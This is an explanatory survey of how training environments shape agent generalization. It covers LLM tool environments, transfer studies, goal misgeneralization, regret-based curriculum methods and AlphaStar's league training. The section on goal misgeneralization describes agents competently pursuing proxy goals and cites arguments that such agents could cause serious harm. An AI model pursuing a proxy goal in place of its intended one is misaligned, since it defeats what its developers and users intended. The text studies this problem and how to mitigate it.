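A language model has an environment in the robot's sense only when developers let it act, for example by giving it access to a shop's order system. *EnvScaler* (Song, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual parts. The environment is a program that stores a *state*, such as a database of customers and orders. It offers *tools*, which are functions the model can call to read or change the state. Written rules limit what the model may do, for instance by forbidding it to cancel an order that has shipped. After each call the program returns a result or an error message, and the model decides what to do next.

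To compute the training reward, Song and colleagues have a language model break each task into conditions that a program can check, such as "the order is marked as cancelled" and "the customer has received a refund". When the model being trained finishes, the program checks the database and gives a reward equal to the share of conditions that hold, regardless of the steps the model took.

Writing such programs by hand is slow, so researchers increasingly have language models write them. Song and colleagues produced 191 environments with about 7,000 tasks this way. Each environment has 19 tools on average and cost roughly a dollar to produce. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes similar generators for websites. One represents each site as a fixed list of states with permitted moves between them, so a program can trace and check every route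 through the site.

### Why a box puzzle beat a simulated household

Developers who can use only a few environments need to know which ones to choose. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters in one of four environments at a time and tested it in the other three. WebShop is a simulated online store. In ALFWorld the model does household chores by typing commands such as "open fridge", and in SciWorld it carries out laboratory experiments in much the same way. Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes a box across a grid to a target without getting it stuck.

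The table shows the percentage of tasks the model completed in environments left out of its most recent training run. Before these runs, the model had already trained on a mixture of examples from WebShop, ALFWorld and SciWorld.

| Trained on | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| ALFWorld | – | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| WebShop | 17.0 | – | 9.0 | 13.8 |
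| Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | – | 13.0 |
| SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | – |

Every score is lower than the one in the top row. When Liu and colleagues write that Sokoban generalizes well, they mean that training on it lowered the SciWorld score less than training on ALFWorld did. That is still surprising, since SciWorld looks much more like ALFWorld than like Sokoban, which is a box puzzle.

They propose that two properties matter more than realism. One is how much information the model has to read at each step, which they measure in characters. Sokoban's descriptions average 3,114 characters and ALFWorld's 1,572. The other is how much planning the task takes, which they measure by the average number of steps, counting every failure as the maximum of 50. They argue that an environment demanding in both respects forces the model to pick out the relevant information and plan ahead, while an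 easier one lets it succeed with habits that work only in that environment.

Four environments are very few for finding such a pattern, and Liu and colleagues themselves call the evidence indicative. The planning scores of Sokoban, SciWorld and ALFWorld are nearly equal, at 44.0, 43.5 and 42.0. The length of Sokoban's descriptions also depends on the researchers' decision to list the coordinates of every wall and box, which they made because the model failed to learn from a more compact grid.

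The model also improved less at Sokoban than at ALFWorld, so it may have had less opportunity to forget other things. To check this, the researchers trained on Sokoban for twice as long, until the model had gained more there than it had in ALFWorld. Its WebShop score stayed well above that of the ALFWorld-trained model, at 36.9% against 30.5%. But its SciWorld score fell to 9.7%, so it lost its earlier advantage on laboratory tasks over the ALFWorld-trained model, which scored 10.0%.

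The better evidence comes from an experiment that changed one property directly. Liu and colleagues added irrelevant text, such as the color of a wall or a monitor showing a shopping page, to the descriptions in half of the training episodes. This resembles the random distracting objects that Tobin and colleagues put on their simulated tables. Scores in other environments rose in 11 of 15 comparisons, fell in three and stayed the same in one. The model in the table scored 25.8% in ALFWorld after training on WebShop with the extra text, compared with 17.0% after training without it and 21.9% before training. Improving on the score from before training was rare, and in most cases the extra text only reduced the drop in score.

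Explicit reasoning had a larger effect. Models that wrote out their reasoning before each action usually kept more of their ability in environments they hadn't trained on. After training on ALFWorld, the model in the table completed 30.5% of WebShop tasks with reasoning and 1.0% without. There were exceptions, such as the WebShop-trained model, which did better at Sokoban without reasoning. The models trained without reasoning were also tested without it, so some of their loss may come from having to act without reasoning during the test rather than from what they learned in training.

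The mixture of examples before training also helped preserve scores in the environments it included, but not in those it left out. Training on Sokoban cut the score on WebShop, which was in the mixture, from 34.4% to 15.0% in the model without the mixture and from 38.3% to 34.0% in the model with it. Sokoban was not in the mixture, and training on ALFWorld cut the Sokoban score from 14.1% to 9.8% in the model with the mixture but raised it slightly in the model without it.

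### Transfer within an environment and between environments

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) found small gains where Liu and colleagues found losses. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, they trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters in one of five environments and tested them in all five. The smaller models gained an average of 51 points in the environment where they trained and 3.3 points in the other four. The larger models gained 41 and 3.4 points.

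Both studies include ALFWorld and WebShop. Training on ALFWorld raised the WebShop score of Xi and colleagues' larger model from 28.6 to 34.3, but lowered the score of one of Liu and colleagues' models from 34.4 to 15.2. The studies used different models, but that may not be the only reason for the difference. Newly learned skills may be the easiest to overwrite, and Liu and colleagues' model could barely use WebShop until the researchers trained it there briefly before the experiment.

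New tasks within a familiar environment were much less of a problem. When the 7-billion-parameter model trained only on the easier WebShop tasks, its score on the harder ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5. A developer who tests only on such tasks would conclude that the model generalizes very well, but would learn almost nothing about how it behaves with different tools.

The averages also hide large differences between pairs of environments. Training the larger model to answer questions with a search engine raised its WebShop score from 28.6 to 47.1. Xi and colleagues found that the model had stopped pasting the whole instruction into the search bar and had learned to search for a few key details. Training in BabyAI, a simple grid world, lowered the WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and the researchers think the model came to rely on the list. As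 with the robot arm that followed the camera viewpoint instead of its instructions, a cue that always worked in training stopped working later.

Adding a training environment can lower performance in new ones. A model trained in TextCraft, a crafting game, scored 38.3 in WebShop, but only 23.0 after further training in BabyAI. Order also mattered, as training in BabyAI and then on the search task gave a TextCraft score almost 16 points higher than the reverse order.

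### Does variety matter more than volume?

Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLVE* that training on more environments improves performance in new ones. They wrote 400 small environments by hand, each of which generates an unlimited supply of problems of one type, such as sorting a list, solving a Sudoku or finding an integral. They trained four language models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 of these environments under the same training setup and tested them on 50 others. More environments led to higher accuracy for all four models. A single environment never runs out of new problems, so a shortage of data can't explain why training on one did worse. However, every single-environment run used the same environment, and a different one might have given a higher or lower baseline.

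The range of difficulty within each environment mattered too. The training program normally makes the problems harder once a model answers at least 90% of the hardest current ones correctly, much like OpenAI's method of widening its simulator ranges for the robot hand. At one point in training, the models had reached levels between 0 and 12, depending on the environment. Zeng and colleagues then drew problems evenly from levels 0 to 20 in every environment. This range included every level the adaptive program had used, yet all the models did worse because many of the problems were too easy or too hard to learn from. Widening a population can therefore waste training time even when nothing is removed from it.

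The evidence from Song and colleagues is less clear on this point. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to imitate a stronger one in different numbers of their generated environments, then tested it on two tool-use benchmarks from other groups. Most of the improvement came from the first 20 environments, and scores rose more slowly after that. But they drew each subset from one fixed collection of examples, so fewer environments apparently also meant fewer examples.

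They also compared the half of their environments most similar to one benchmark with the half least similar, based on descriptions of the topics and tools. Training on either half worked about equally well. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding that surface resemblance is a poor guide, and it suggests that the model learned general habits of using tools. But the 8-billion-parameter model did not improve on benchmark tasks where the tool it needed was missing, a situation that the training data did not include. Its score on these tasks went from 33.5 to 33.0 after imitation training, while its overall score rose from 28.9 to 37.0. A smaller model improved on the missing-tool tasks, from 20 to 24.

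The comparisons that bear on variety and volume differ in both respects that matter here:

| What the researchers varied | Same amount of training? | What the test contained |
|---|---|---|
| Game levels (Cobbe and colleagues) | Yes | New levels of the same game |
| Layouts, objects and recipes (Seth and colleagues) | Yes | New tasks under the same rules |
| 1 to 144 lifting tasks (Korniak and colleagues) | No | New scenes and objects to lift |
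| Eight scenes or eight objects (Korniak and colleagues) | Yes | New scenes and objects to lift |
| 1 to 256 puzzle types (Zeng and colleagues) | Yes | New puzzle types from the same collection |
| Up to 140 tool environments (Song and colleagues) | Apparently not | Tool-use benchmarks from other groups |

In studies that held the amount of training constant, relevant variety improved performance on new cases, but those cases all came from the same family of tasks as the training. When the new environments had different goals and interfaces, as in LIBERO and the studies by Liu and Xi, performance improved only slightly, stayed the same or got worse. Liu's and Xi's teams trained in only one or a few environments, so we can't tell from their results how training in many would affect performance. Their models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, are also far smaller than today's leading systems.

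Zeng and colleagues come closest to testing whether training on a large population of environments helps on different kinds of tasks. They trained a model on all 400 environments and tested it on six standard benchmarks in mathematics, programming and logic. Its average score rose by 3.4 points, while continuing its original training instead, for more than three times as long, added only 0.5. The original training already drew on about 136,000 varied problems, and the model had stopped improving on them. The comparison therefore shows the value of new material at least as much as that of variety. Separating the two would require training models on different numbers of environments for the same length of time, then testing them on benchmarks like these.

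## What happens when the situations that reveal the right goal are rare in training?

A training population can contain thousands of different levels that nearly all share one misleading feature. Suppose a simulated mouse is trained to find cheese in mazes. The walls differ from maze to maze, but the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner. Going to the corner then earns almost as much reward as going to the cheese, so training may well produce a mouse that heads for the corner. If the cheese is later placed elsewhere, that mouse still navigates the maze skilfully, but it goes to the empty corner instead of the cheese.

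This failure is called *goal misgeneralization*. In new situations, the agent competently pursues a *proxy goal*, which matched the intended goal in training but no longer does. The reward was correct, since the mouse earned points only for cheese. This also differs from a loss of skill, which would make the mouse bump into walls or get stuck.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In one, they trained agents on CoinRun with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin to random places, the agents generally ran past it to the end. CoinRun's levels vary a great deal, but none of that variety separated the coin from the end of the level. When the coin was placed randomly in just 2% of training levels, the agents went for it far more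 often, and a larger share helped further.

A little variety in training was not always enough to teach agents the right goal. In one maze game, the cheese appeared at random within a region around one corner during training. Agents trained on larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere, but they kept relying on its usual location until the region was quite large. In another maze, an agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line, which gave it no reason to prefer the shape to the color. When it then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem in 89% of 102 tests.

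Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralization may be more dangerous than incompetence, because a capable agent can use its skills to bring about very bad outcomes. The problem may also get worse as agents improve. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) considers an agent that plans with a model of the world and a separate model of what is rewarding. If its model of what is rewarding is wrong, improving its model of the world makes it better at pursuing the wrong goal.

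### Why a high average return is not enough

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) worked out when ordinary training can produce such an agent. They divide levels into two kinds. In most training levels, any policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. In the others, which can be called *revealing levels*, a policy can be optimal for the proxy goal and still fall more than some amount C short of the best possible return on the true goal. Mazes with the cheese away from the corner are usually revealing.

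Let α be the share of revealing levels in training and β their share in deployment. Returns lie between 0 and 1. Training rarely finds the best policy, so suppose it could produce any policy whose average training return is within ε of the highest possible. By the first theorem, if α ≤ ε, at least one of these policies pursues the proxy goal perfectly in deployment and falls more than β · C short of the best average return there.

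For example, suppose the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training mazes, every maze is solvable, and the mouse gets a return of 1 if it finds the cheese and 0 otherwise. A mouse that always goes to the corner, and never comes across the cheese on the way, has an average return of 0.99. This mouse passes if training accepts any policy within 2% of the best possible return. In a deployment where 90% of mazes have the cheese elsewhere, its average return drops to 0.1. The coverage bound permits exactly this 90% failure rate, because mazes with the cheese elsewhere are 90 times as common in deployment as in training, and the mouse's failure rate in training is 1%.

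As with the two football robots, average return can favor the wrong policy. A second mouse that always looks for the cheese, but gets lost 2% of the time in any maze, averages only 0.98 in training and would average the same in deployment.

The theorem shows that training can produce the wrong policy, not that it will. Which near-optimal policy it produces depends on the network, the learning algorithm and what the agent observes.

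### Minimax regret

For a policy π in a level θ, regret (the shortfall from the best possible return) is:

G(π, θ) = max V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ), with the maximum over all policies π′.

Here V is the expected return. The mouse that goes to the corner has a regret of 0 in most mazes and 1, the maximum possible, in the revealing ones. The mouse that sometimes gets lost has a regret of 0.02 everywhere. A *minimax-regret* policy has the lowest possible maximum regret over all levels, so the second mouse does better on this objective however rare the revealing mazes are.

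The second theorem generalizes this. If a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable, its average return in deployment is within ε of the best possible for any mix of the allowed levels, regardless of the share α. To prove this, Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the policy can see the whole level, so a single policy could in principle act optimally in every level, and the lowest achievable worst-case regret is 0. A policy within ε of that has a regret of at most ε in each level, and therefore at most ε on average over any mix of levels.

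The guarantee weakens if the agent cannot tell which level it is in. Suppose fog hides the cheese, so that no policy can get its expected regret below 0.4 in the worst mix of mazes. A policy that also has a regret of 0.4 in clear mazes still achieves the lowest possible worst-case regret, so the objective does not favor improving it there.

Regret is also 0 in impossible levels, such as mazes with the cheese walled off, so an algorithm that looks for high regret has no reason to choose them. An algorithm that looks for the lowest return will choose them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues selected levels for low return in one of their maze worlds, and in most runs about 80% of the selected mazes were unsolvable, compared with 18% of the usual training mazes. The agents did poorly even with the cheese in its usual place.

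### Three algorithms that look for high-regret levels

Training for minimax regret requires finding the levels where the current policy's regret is highest, and these change as the policy learns. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues named this kind of training *unsupervised environment design* in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020). Developers provide a simulator with adjustable features, such as wall positions, and an algorithm sets them to suit the agent's current abilities. Domain randomization, by contrast, does not adapt to the agent.

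Computing regret exactly requires the best possible return in each level, which is usually unknown. PAIRED, a method from Dennis and colleagues, estimates regret using a second agent. In each round, a generator network builds a maze by placing the start, the goal and the walls one at a time. Both agents then play the maze several times. The algorithm estimates the first agent's regret as the second agent's best return minus the first agent's average return. It rewards the generator and the second agent when this difference is large, and the first agent when it is small.

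The generator gets no reward for an unsolvable maze, because both agents fail. If agents get more reward for finishing quickly, the generator does best with the easiest maze that the second agent can solve and the first cannot. The mazes therefore start simple and become harder as the first agent improves. Dennis and colleagues prove that the first agent learns a minimax-regret policy if training settles at an equilibrium, where neither the first agent nor the generator and second agent acting together could do better by changing strategy. They acknowledge that training may never reach such an equilibrium.

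The trained agents were tested in difficult mazes designed by a person. PAIRED agents solved one called Labyrinth in 40% of trials and another called Maze in 18%. Agents trained with domain randomization never solved either, and agents trained on levels chosen for low return solved Labyrinth in 10% of trials and never solved Maze.

PAIRED's generator is hard to train because it places dozens of blocks and then gets a single score for all of them. The estimate of regret also depends on how good the second agent is. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) applied PAIRED to a car-racing game, where the generator often produced simple tracks that happened to suit the second agent.

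*Prioritized level replay* samples levels from an ordinary random generator instead of training a generator, and it returns to the useful levels. The original version, in *Prioritized Level Replay* (2020), scored a level highly if the agent's results on it differed greatly from its network's predictions. Jiang and colleagues replaced this score with an estimate of regret. Their version alternates at random between two steps. In one, the algorithm draws new levels, runs the current policy on them and stores those with the highest estimated regret, without training on any. In the other, it trains the agent on levels from the store and updates their scores. When choosing from the store, it favors levels with high scores and levels it has not used for a while, since old scores go out of date as the policy changes.

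Most new levels are ordinary, so training on them pulls the policy back toward a high average return. This is a reason to run the agent on new levels without training on the results, even though that seems wasteful. If a share p of training uses stored levels and the rest uses random ones, Jiang and colleagues prove that the policy's worst-case regret at equilibrium exceeds the minimum by at most 2(1 − p) times the range of possible returns. With returns between 0 and 1 and half the training on random levels, this limit is 1, which is no guarantee because regret can't exceed 1 anyway. If all training uses stored levels (p = 1), the policy reaches the minimum.

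Replay can reuse only the levels that random sampling has found. ACCEL, which Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, adds a third step. After the agent trains on a stored level, the algorithm makes a few random changes to the level, such as adding or removing a wall. It then estimates the agent's regret on the new version and stores that version if the regret is high. This assumes that small edits change the regret only a little, so that one difficult level leads to many similar ones. In their maze experiment, the algorithm started from empty rooms and built complex mazes. Agents trained this way solved nearly all the test mazes, while those trained with replay alone solved fewer than 80%.

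### Testing the theory in three grid worlds

Researchers developed these methods mainly to give agents better skills and faster training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues asked whether they would also find the rare levels that separate the true goal from a proxy. They built three grid worlds, based on the earlier experiments of Langosco and colleagues:

| World | True goal | Proxy goal | Usual training level | Revealing level |
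|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese anywhere |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish apart |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests |

In the third world, the mouse uses up one key for each chest it opens. Collecting every key is a good strategy when keys are scarce, but it wastes time when there are ten keys and three chests.

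The researchers varied the share of revealing levels from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. They trained agents with domain randomization, replay and ACCEL, and tested each agent on 256 revealing levels. In each world, all three methods trained for the same number of steps, 200 million in the first two worlds and 400 million in the third. The regret-based methods took roughly twice as long because they also had to run the agent on levels to score them.

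Agents trained with domain randomization learned the wrong goal unless levels that reveal the right goal made up at least about 10% of training in Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests, and about 1% in Cheese on a Dish. The agents that failed were still skilled. They did well on the usual levels, and on the revealing ones they reached the corner or the dish, or gathered more keys than they could use.

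The regret-based methods generally succeeded at lower shares. In Cheese in the Corner, all of them worked at 1%, and some at less. In most cases they selected revealing levels much more often than the generator produced them, as the theory predicts while the agent still pursues the proxy goal. The best combination was ACCEL with exact regret, which the researchers computed by solving each maze with a separate program. It worked well in all three worlds at every share above zero, including 0.001%. Exact regret is not available for most real tasks, so this result shows what better estimates could achieve.

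Longer training helped domain randomization only a little. In Cheese on a Dish, when 0.1% of training levels revealed the right goal, agents gradually learned it after the first 200 million steps. When the share was lower, agents trained for 1.5 billion steps still did worse than most of the regret-based methods did after 200 million.

The percentage of revealing levels needed depends heavily on the design of the worlds. In Cheese on a Dish, the researchers gave the agent six copies of the dish's position and one of the cheese's, to encourage it to learn the proxy. With one copy of each, even domain randomization did fairly well with few revealing levels. Adding copies of the dish's position made domain randomization do much worse but hardly affected the regret-based methods. CoinRun agents improved greatly with 2% revealing levels, but agents in Cheese in the Corner needed about 10%, so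 developers cannot assume that any fixed percentage will be enough for a new task.

Even some agents that usually found the cheese missed it in certain positions when it was moved around a single maze.

### What happens when the regret estimate is wrong

For a more realistic test, Abdel Sadek and colleagues estimated regret as the agent's highest return so far on a level minus its current average return on that level. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than domain randomization in Keys and Chests. An agent is unlikely to open several chests by luck when a maze has only three, so its highest return on a revealing level stayed low, and so did the estimated regret. The faulty estimate hurt replay less than ACCEL, and the researchers suggest this is because ACCEL has more freedom to change the levels.

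Other common estimates use a critic, which here predicts how much reward is still to come. *Positive value loss* counts only the moments when the agent does better than the critic predicted. *Maximum Monte Carlo* subtracts the critic's prediction from the highest return so far in that level. Suppose the critic expects a return of 0.9 as the mouse heads for the corner, the corner is empty, and the episode ends there. The estimates would be:

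| | Mouse has never found the cheese in this maze | Mouse once found it by luck |
|---|---|---|
| True regret | 1 | 1 |
| Positive value loss | 0 | 0 |
| Maximum Monte Carlo | −0.9 | 0.1 |
| Highest return minus current average | 0 | 1 |

The problem shows up only in the last estimate, and only after a lucky success. The critic could plausibly learn the proxy goal too. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that the critic predicted a high reward at the end of the level whether or not the coin was there.

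Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) later found similar faults in ordinary navigation tasks. In *No Regrets*, they examined 2,500 levels in which a simulated robot had to reach a target using laser distance readings. They compared the two critic-based estimates with the robot's success rate p in each level and with the level's *learnability*, p(1 − p). Learnability is highest when the robot succeeds half the time and zero when it always succeeds or always fails. Maximum Monte Carlo did not correlate with learnability, and positive value loss correlated only weakly. Both also gave high scores to levels the robot had already mastered, where further training taught it little.

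The minimax-regret objective itself did not seem to be at fault. When Rutherford and colleagues selected only from solvable levels and used the failure rate as a close substitute for regret, the robots did very well. Without that limit, the failure rate favored unsolvable levels and the results were poor.

Rutherford and colleagues therefore proposed selecting levels by learnability. By default, their method runs the policy on 5,000 random levels, keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability, and trains on a mixture of these and new random levels. Their agents outperformed those trained with domain randomization, replay or ACCEL when each method was tested on the levels where its own agents did worst. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses the same score. The score suits tasks that end in clear success or failure, but would need changing for tasks with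 many possible returns.

However, learnability could be a poor guide to revealing levels. If the mouse happens to find the cheese in 2% of its attempts at a revealing maze, the maze has a regret of 0.98 but a learnability of only about 0.02, compared with 0.25 for a maze it solves half the time. If it never finds the cheese, the learnability is zero. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) raises the same objection for levels that are hard but possible. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that nobody had studied learnability as a remedy for goal misgeneralization.

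A related experiment suggests that the concern is justified. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, added a key and a locked door to a standard maze task. In most random mazes the agent can walk around the door, but in a few the door blocks the only path and the agent has to fetch the key first. All the test mazes required the key. Selecting levels by learnability worked poorly, and replay with either critic-based estimate did extremely badly. The agents failed to learn a skill, rather than learning the wrong goal, but in both cases training has to find the few levels that require different behavior.

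Mead and colleagues designed an estimate that measures how far the critic's prediction of the agent's prospects has fallen from its earlier peak. In the mouse example, it would register the drop from 0.9 to 0 at the empty corner. The critic may also overestimate the agent's prospects in unsolvable mazes, so the method gives a score of zero to any maze the agent has never solved. A maze that reveals the right goal would therefore still score zero until the agent happened to solve it once.

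With the new estimate, replay became the best of the methods that select from random mazes. A generator that builds the maze while the agent explores it did better still. It creates only the parts that come into view, so each of its choices gets feedback sooner than in PAIRED. Its advantage grew when the training mazes were enlarged from 13 squares across to 17 and 21, because random mazes of that size seldom make the key necessary. Training with this generator took about four times as long as with replay or ACCEL.

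### Levels that the generator never makes

A method can't select a revealing level that it can't produce. In the main experiments of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, ACCEL could move walls and the mouse's starting point but could not move the cheese out of the corner. When the random generator always put the cheese there, it stayed there in ACCEL's levels, and the agents learned the wrong goal. In a separate experiment, ACCEL's edits could put the cheese anywhere. ACCEL then found revealing levels, and its agents learned the right goal even when the random generator never made such levels.

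The researchers did not have to label the revealing levels for the algorithm, but someone had to make the cheese's position adjustable. That is easy in a maze but harder when developers don't suspect that a feature matters, or when the simulator cannot represent it. The second theorem covers only the levels in the allowed set, so its guarantee does not apply if the two goals diverge in some other way during deployment.

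The reward also has to be correct in the rare levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that it is, but note that developers may specify rewards badly for unusual cases. Suppose the program rewards the mouse for reaching the corner when the cheese is somewhere else. A mouse that goes to the cheese would then have high regret. Replay and ACCEL would concentrate on those mazes and train the mouse to ignore the cheese, whereas under domain randomization the faulty mazes would remain a small part of training.

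## Does training against a league of opponents produce a strong all-round player?

The agents in the last three sections mostly had to cope with new physics, tracks, tools and mazes. An agent that competes also has to cope with its opponents' strategies, and in many games no single strategy beats all the others. Rock-paper-scissors is the simplest example. Game theorists call such games *non-transitive*, because strategy A can beat B and B can beat C while A still loses to C.

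Suppose an agent starts by always playing rock and then trains in self-play against its latest copy. Each time, it switches to the *best response*, the policy that does best against that opponent. It moves from rock to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock, and repeats this cycle forever. Every version beats the one before it, so engineers who compare only neighboring versions would think the agent was steadily improving, even though the tenth version is identical to the first.

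*Fictitious play*, an algorithm from 1951, trains the agent against the average of all past opponents instead of its latest copy. In rock-paper-scissors, after one round of rock and one of paper, the best response to the history is paper again. Once paper has become common enough, scissors does better, and later rock does. The agent still cycles through the moves, in longer and longer runs, but each run makes up a smaller part of the history, and each move's share of the history approaches one third. The agent's newest response is still a single move that another move beats, so to be safe, the agent has to draw its move at random from the whole history.

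The even mixture is a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Its *exploitability*, which is how much a policy loses to the opponent best at beating it, is zero. But on average the even mixture never wins more than it loses, even against someone who always plays rock. The table compares four players against a training population of half rock and half paper, with a win scored as +1, a loss as −1 and a draw as 0.

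| Player | Average payoff in training | Payoff against its worst opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Always rock | −0.5 | −1 |
| Always paper | +0.5 | −1 |
| Always scissors | 0 | −1 |
| Even mixture | 0 | 0 |

Training on this population produces a player that always chooses paper and loses every game to scissors. Adding a few scissors players would not help, because if the rest of the population stays evenly split between rock and paper, paper remains the best response until scissors makes up a third of the total. As with the two football robots, a player can win more on average and still have an exploitable weakness.

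### Building a pool of opponents

Most games have far too many strategies to list, so researchers have to build the pool of opponents as they go. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, described a general way to do this, called *policy-space response oracles*:

1. Start with a pool that contains one policy, which acts at random.
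2. Let the policies in the pool play each other, and record the average results in a payoff table.
3. Use the table to compute a mixture, which gives each policy a probability.
4. Train a new policy by reinforcement learning against opponents drawn from that mixture.
5. Add the new policy to the pool and go back to step 2.

Several older methods differ only in step 3. Putting all the weight on the newest policy gives the circular training described above. Equal weights give fictitious play. The *double oracle* algorithm uses a Nash equilibrium of the payoff table. In rock-paper-scissors, if the pool starts with only rock, the best response is paper. Paper beats rock, so the equilibrium of this two-policy pool is to play only paper, and the next best response is scissors. With all three in the pool, the equilibrium is to play each equally often, and no new policy can beat it on average.

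The algorithm reached the right answer only after adding every strategy in the game, and Lanctot and colleagues note that this can happen in other games too. Fictitious play is sure to approach an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, but not in games generally. Double oracle needs a true best response at every step, but reinforcement learning only approximates one and may miss a good strategy altogether. If training never discovered scissors, the pool would settle on paper, and the payoff table would not reveal the mistake. The table also grows quickly, reaching 100 million entries with 100 policies for each of four players.

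Equilibrium mixtures can also give some policies no weight, so new policies never train against them and may play badly against weaker or more unusual opponents. Lanctot and colleagues therefore gave every policy in the pool a minimum probability.

In a game of laser tag, agents trained in ordinary pairs did worse when matched with agents from separate training runs. The pair's combined score fell by 34% to 72%, depending on the map. For agents trained with a pool, it fell by 5.5% to 15%. On two of the three maps, the drop was larger when these agents used only their last policy instead of the whole mixture.

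In a six-card poker game, the pool-based methods won more against a set of fixed opponents, one of which played at random. But neural fictitious self-play, a version of fictitious play that uses neural networks, ended with lower exploitability, which researchers can calculate exactly in so small a game. Lanctot and colleagues suggest that the pool-based agents had learned to recognize an opponent's flaws and adapt to them, while neural fictitious self-play was approaching a safe equilibrium. A pool-based agent would therefore be the better choice for a tournament full of weak players, but not for a match against a well-prepared rival.

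Researchers are still extending this family of methods. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) presents one recent variant, and *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) uses language models to generate the policies as code.

### AlphaStar's league

The best-known use of a pool is AlphaStar, which DeepMind built to play StarCraft II. Two players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, and each sees only part of the map. Each player commands one of three races, which have different units. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes how twelve agents were trained at once. The training program periodically saved frozen copies of the agents, and these copies formed a *league* of nearly 900 players by the end of the 44 days of training.

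The agents had three roles:

| | Main agents | Main exploiters | League exploiters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Opponents | Current main agents and past players | Main agents | All past players |
| A copy joins the league | Every 2 billion steps | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | After beating every league player in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps |
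| Chance of a reset at that point | None | 100% | 25% |

The main agents are the ones that DeepMind wanted to use. A main exploiter only has to find something that beats them, such as a surprise attack that would fail against anyone who expected it. A copy of the exploiter then joins the league, and the main agents keep playing against it until they learn to beat it. A league exploiter searches for strategies that no player in the league can beat. Resetting an exploiter returns it to a policy that imitates human players, and its next search may lead to a different weakness.

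If the main agents met all past players equally often, they would waste most of their games on opponents they always beat. Vinyals and colleagues therefore choose opponents by a rule called *prioritized fictitious self-play*. Let x(B) be the agent's current chance of beating past player B. The probability of playing B is

P(B) = f(x(B)) / Σ f(x(C)), with f(x) = (1 − x)^p,

where the sum runs over all candidates C, and a larger p concentrates the games on the hardest opponents. Suppose p is 2 and there are three candidates, which the agent beats in 90%, 50% and 10% of games. It then plays about 1% of these games against the easiest, 23% against the middle one and 76% against the hardest. An opponent that never wins gets no games.

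This shifts the goal from a high average toward a good worst case, much as selecting levels for high regret does in mazes. If all opponents had equal weight, the main agent could ignore an exploiter's trick that was one strategy among hundreds and lose little average return. The rule schedules more games against the trick for as long as it works, but it can select only opponents already in the league.

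An agent also learns little from an opponent that always wins. The main exploiters start out much weaker than the main agents. When an exploiter wins less than 20% of its games, it also practices against older versions of the main agents, weighting each by f(x) = x(1 − x), where x is the exploiter's chance of winning. This favors opponents of about its own strength. Rutherford and colleagues later used the same score to select levels for a simulated robot.

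Half of a main agent's games were against opponents chosen by the rule from all past players, and 35% were ordinary self-play. The remaining 15% were against past main exploiters and older main players that the agent could no longer beat.

### Variety from human players

The league took some of its strategies from human players. Trial and error is unlikely to lead an agent from ground units to aircraft, because the agent will lose more games if it builds aircraft before it knows how to use them. Vinyals and colleagues first trained every agent to imitate human play in 971,000 recorded games from the top 22% of players. During reinforcement learning, they penalized agents for moving too far from the policy learned by imitation. In some games, they also rewarded the main agents for following a strategy drawn from human games, described by features such as the first 20 units and buildings.

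Human data had the largest effect on playing strength of all the components the researchers tested. They compared versions of a main agent in a simplified setting, with one map and one race, and rated each with Elo, a scale based on wins and losses. An agent without any human data reached 149 points, below the game's "very easy" computer player at 418. Starting from the imitating policy raised the rating to 1,020, adding the penalty raised it to 1,400, and adding the sampled strategies raised it to 1,540. Much of AlphaStar's variety therefore came from the human games it was trained on. A developer without such records, as in a new game or a new kind of security work, should not expect a league to do as well.

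### What the league added

Vinyals and colleagues also compared ways of choosing opponents, using only main agents. The last column gives an agent's win rate against the past version of itself that it beat least often, averaged over training.

| Opponents in training | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, favoring those that still win | 1,273 | 70% |
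| Latest version only | 1,519 | 46% |
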